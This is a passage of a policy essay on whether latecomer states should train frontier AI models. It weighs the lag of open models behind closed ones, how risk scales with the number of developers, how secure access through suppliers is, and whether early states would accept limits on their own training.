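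An eight-month lag hardly matters for a mathematics tutor, but it matters more for a bank trying to keep out criminals who use the newest models. The World Bank names fraud detection and cyberdefence as the areas where up-to-date models matter most.

Abecassis and colleagues expected the lag to grow. They argued in 2025 that security agencies would press companies not to publish open models once those models became capable enough to help with serious attacks. Measurements so far show little sign of a growing lag. AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag has narrowed on its tests. However, the World Bank cites figures showing that the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025.

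Even if the lag stays short, it depends on what a few companies currently choose to publish. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, two of the open models that AISI and Epoch rank highest, come from Chinese developers. If China joined an agreement to limit dangerous AI, the agreement might well cover publication too.

The middle answer is in some tension with the safety argument. Latecomers can do without frontier training largely because open models exist, and a strict safety agreement could take those models away. A ceiling on training that still let developers publish everything below it would have the opposite effect, because the best closed models would improve more slowly and open ones could catch up.

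### Does danger grow with each developer?

One kind of danger from frontier AI grows with the number of states developing it. Suppose two early states and a latecomer would each have an independent 3% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Keeping the latecomer out would lower the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from 8.7% to 5.9%, a worthwhile reduction, but closing one of the existing programmes would lower it by the same amount.

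Another kind of danger could arise once, from whoever first builds a system that people can't control. If an early state is going to build such a system anyway, stopping a latecomer ten years behind would barely reduce this danger. A latecomer close behind may increase it by pushing the leaders to hurry, leaving them less time for safety work.

Who publishes a model may matter more for misuse than who trains it. If an open model can do in October what the best closed model could do in March, people in every country can soon get the same capabilities, including in countries that have never trained a model. A rule that stopped Brazil from training models but let a Chinese company publish them would do little to keep those capabilities from Brazilian criminals.

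There is little direct evidence about any of this. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities are judgements, and experts differ enormously. The measured lag of open models is better evidence, but only about misuse.

If the danger grows mostly with the number of developers, there is a good case for having few of them, but it doesn't establish which few. If the danger comes mostly from the first developer, the argument from risk supports a halt for everyone, and an exclusive regime would be unfair while adding little safety. Neither possibility supports an unlimited right for each state. A defender of that right would have to show that another developer makes the world safer, for example by checking the power of the first two. Abecassis and colleagues come close to this when they argue that a joint project could encourage safer practices elsewhere by competing for scarce researchers.

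### Can anyone guarantee access?

The security of a latecomer's access depends on the type of access it has. If it pays to use a model on the developer's computers, the developer can end the service within hours. If it has downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back, although the model will slowly become outdated. It also needs chips to run the model. These wear out, and most come from companies that depend on American technology.

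The early states normally want customers. The World Bank explains that each country that joins an American or Chinese system spreads the costs over more users and extends the supplier's influence. Both governments therefore promote their technology abroad, the United States through an export programme it launched in 2025 and China through its Digital Silk Road. Their rivalry also gives buyers some protection, because a government that dislikes Washington's terms can go to Beijing. That protection would weaken if the two ran an exclusive regime together.

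Abecassis and colleagues list many ways in which a supplier could exploit its position, but the incidents they cite are cloud outages, not government decisions to cut off another state. Controls on chips and rare earths are better examples of governments changing the terms of supply. The United States added Malaysia and four other countries to its chip licensing rules in November 2026. China announced export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, and then suspended several of them until November 2026. Neither case involved a state losing access to AI models, but both show how quickly a supplier can change its terms.

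Access can also fail without any such decision, even under a contract with a reliable supplier. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

A supplier can influence a government without threatening it. The World Bank compares AI with genetically modified crops, over which the United States and the European Union disagreed in the late 1990s. Countries with close ties to the EU tended to ratify a treaty on the safety of such crops early, while those closer to the United States were slower to support it or never did. A government whose hospitals rely on American AI models might likewise avoid offending the United States, even if the United States has never threatened to withdraw them. That would weaken the government's voice as well as its independence, whereas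 the middle answer is meant to provide both benefits and a voice.

Rich countries were late in delivering the climate money they had promised, and by some counts delivered much less. Stauffacher concludes from this that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early" for states to believe in it. He suggests helping countries adapt open models, building regional computing centres, and paying for open models as public goods. He cites Switzerland's Apertus model as an example because its developers published the weights, data and training method.

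The climate treaties make what developing countries do depend partly on the support they receive. An AI agreement could extend this rule to make access more secure, by letting a latecomer's promise not to train frontier models lapse if its access stopped. But the threat to resume training is not credible if the latecomer has no engineers or chips, and if it does succeed in training, the result is another frontier developer. Delivering weights and chips in advance would be safer than relying on the threat.

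Hosting foreign data centres could also help a latecomer. The World Bank notes that a company loses bargaining power once it has built an expensive data centre, because it can't move the building. The latecomer could respond to a cut-off by taking control of the data centres on its soil, although the owner might be able to disable the computers remotely first.

The Bank warns that pursuing national self-sufficiency in AI could be a "development trap", because a country that builds its own chips, data centres and models loses the savings from scale and still needs foreign parts. It recommends that countries use several suppliers and open models, and bargain jointly. This is sensible advice for a country choosing what to buy, but the argument is about cost. A state may reasonably pay more for a service that nobody can withdraw, just as many countries grow some of their own food even when imports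 are cheaper.

No AI access treaty exists yet, so the evidence here comes from other promises and from changes in trade policy. It is strong enough to show that a promise of access alone is insufficient. It is also the best support for the first answer, though mainly for states that could realistically train frontier models together. A coalition of middle powers with its own frontier model would not have to rely on anyone's promise of access, at least until it needed new American chips.

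### Would early states accept limits themselves?

The argument from risk is fair to latecomers only if it also limits the states that developed frontier AI first, and so far those states have offered little beyond Trump's talk of joint guardrails with China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the UN's AI talks cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. It predicts that the talks will help other countries agree on common terms, tests and incident reports, which would be useful but would give those countries little control over frontier AI.

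The early states have some reason to accept limits, because each fears what the other might build and a rule based on capabilities would treat them alike. Stauffacher thinks this means rivals could negotiate such a rule. He also thinks most other countries will refuse a binding agreement that looks like "pulling up the ladder", so the early states may have to limit themselves if they want broad support. The US Senate's vote before Kyoto suggests Washington would insist on Chinese limits too, but a deal on AI would include those from the start.

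Early states also have strong reasons to refuse a low ceiling. They would give up income, influence and the military advantages they hope for by accepting one. They could also use chip controls to get much of the safety benefit of restricting latecomers, without giving up anything themselves. The evidence on whether they would accept a ceiling consists of speeches, incentives and a few forecasts, so nobody should be confident either way. At present, it gives latecomers more reason to doubt than to expect that a limit would be mutual.

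If the early states refused limits on training frontier models, latecomers would not thereby gain a right to train them, because the early states are not the only ones at risk. A state that ignores a rule can hardly complain when others ignore it too, but third parties still can. In the climate case, an American refusal to cut emissions would weaken any American complaint about India's coal plants, but the plants' emissions would still harm Bangladesh. Similarly, if India trained a dangerous frontier model after the United States had refused all limits, the United States would have no standing to object, but Bangladesh could still object to the conduct of both countries.
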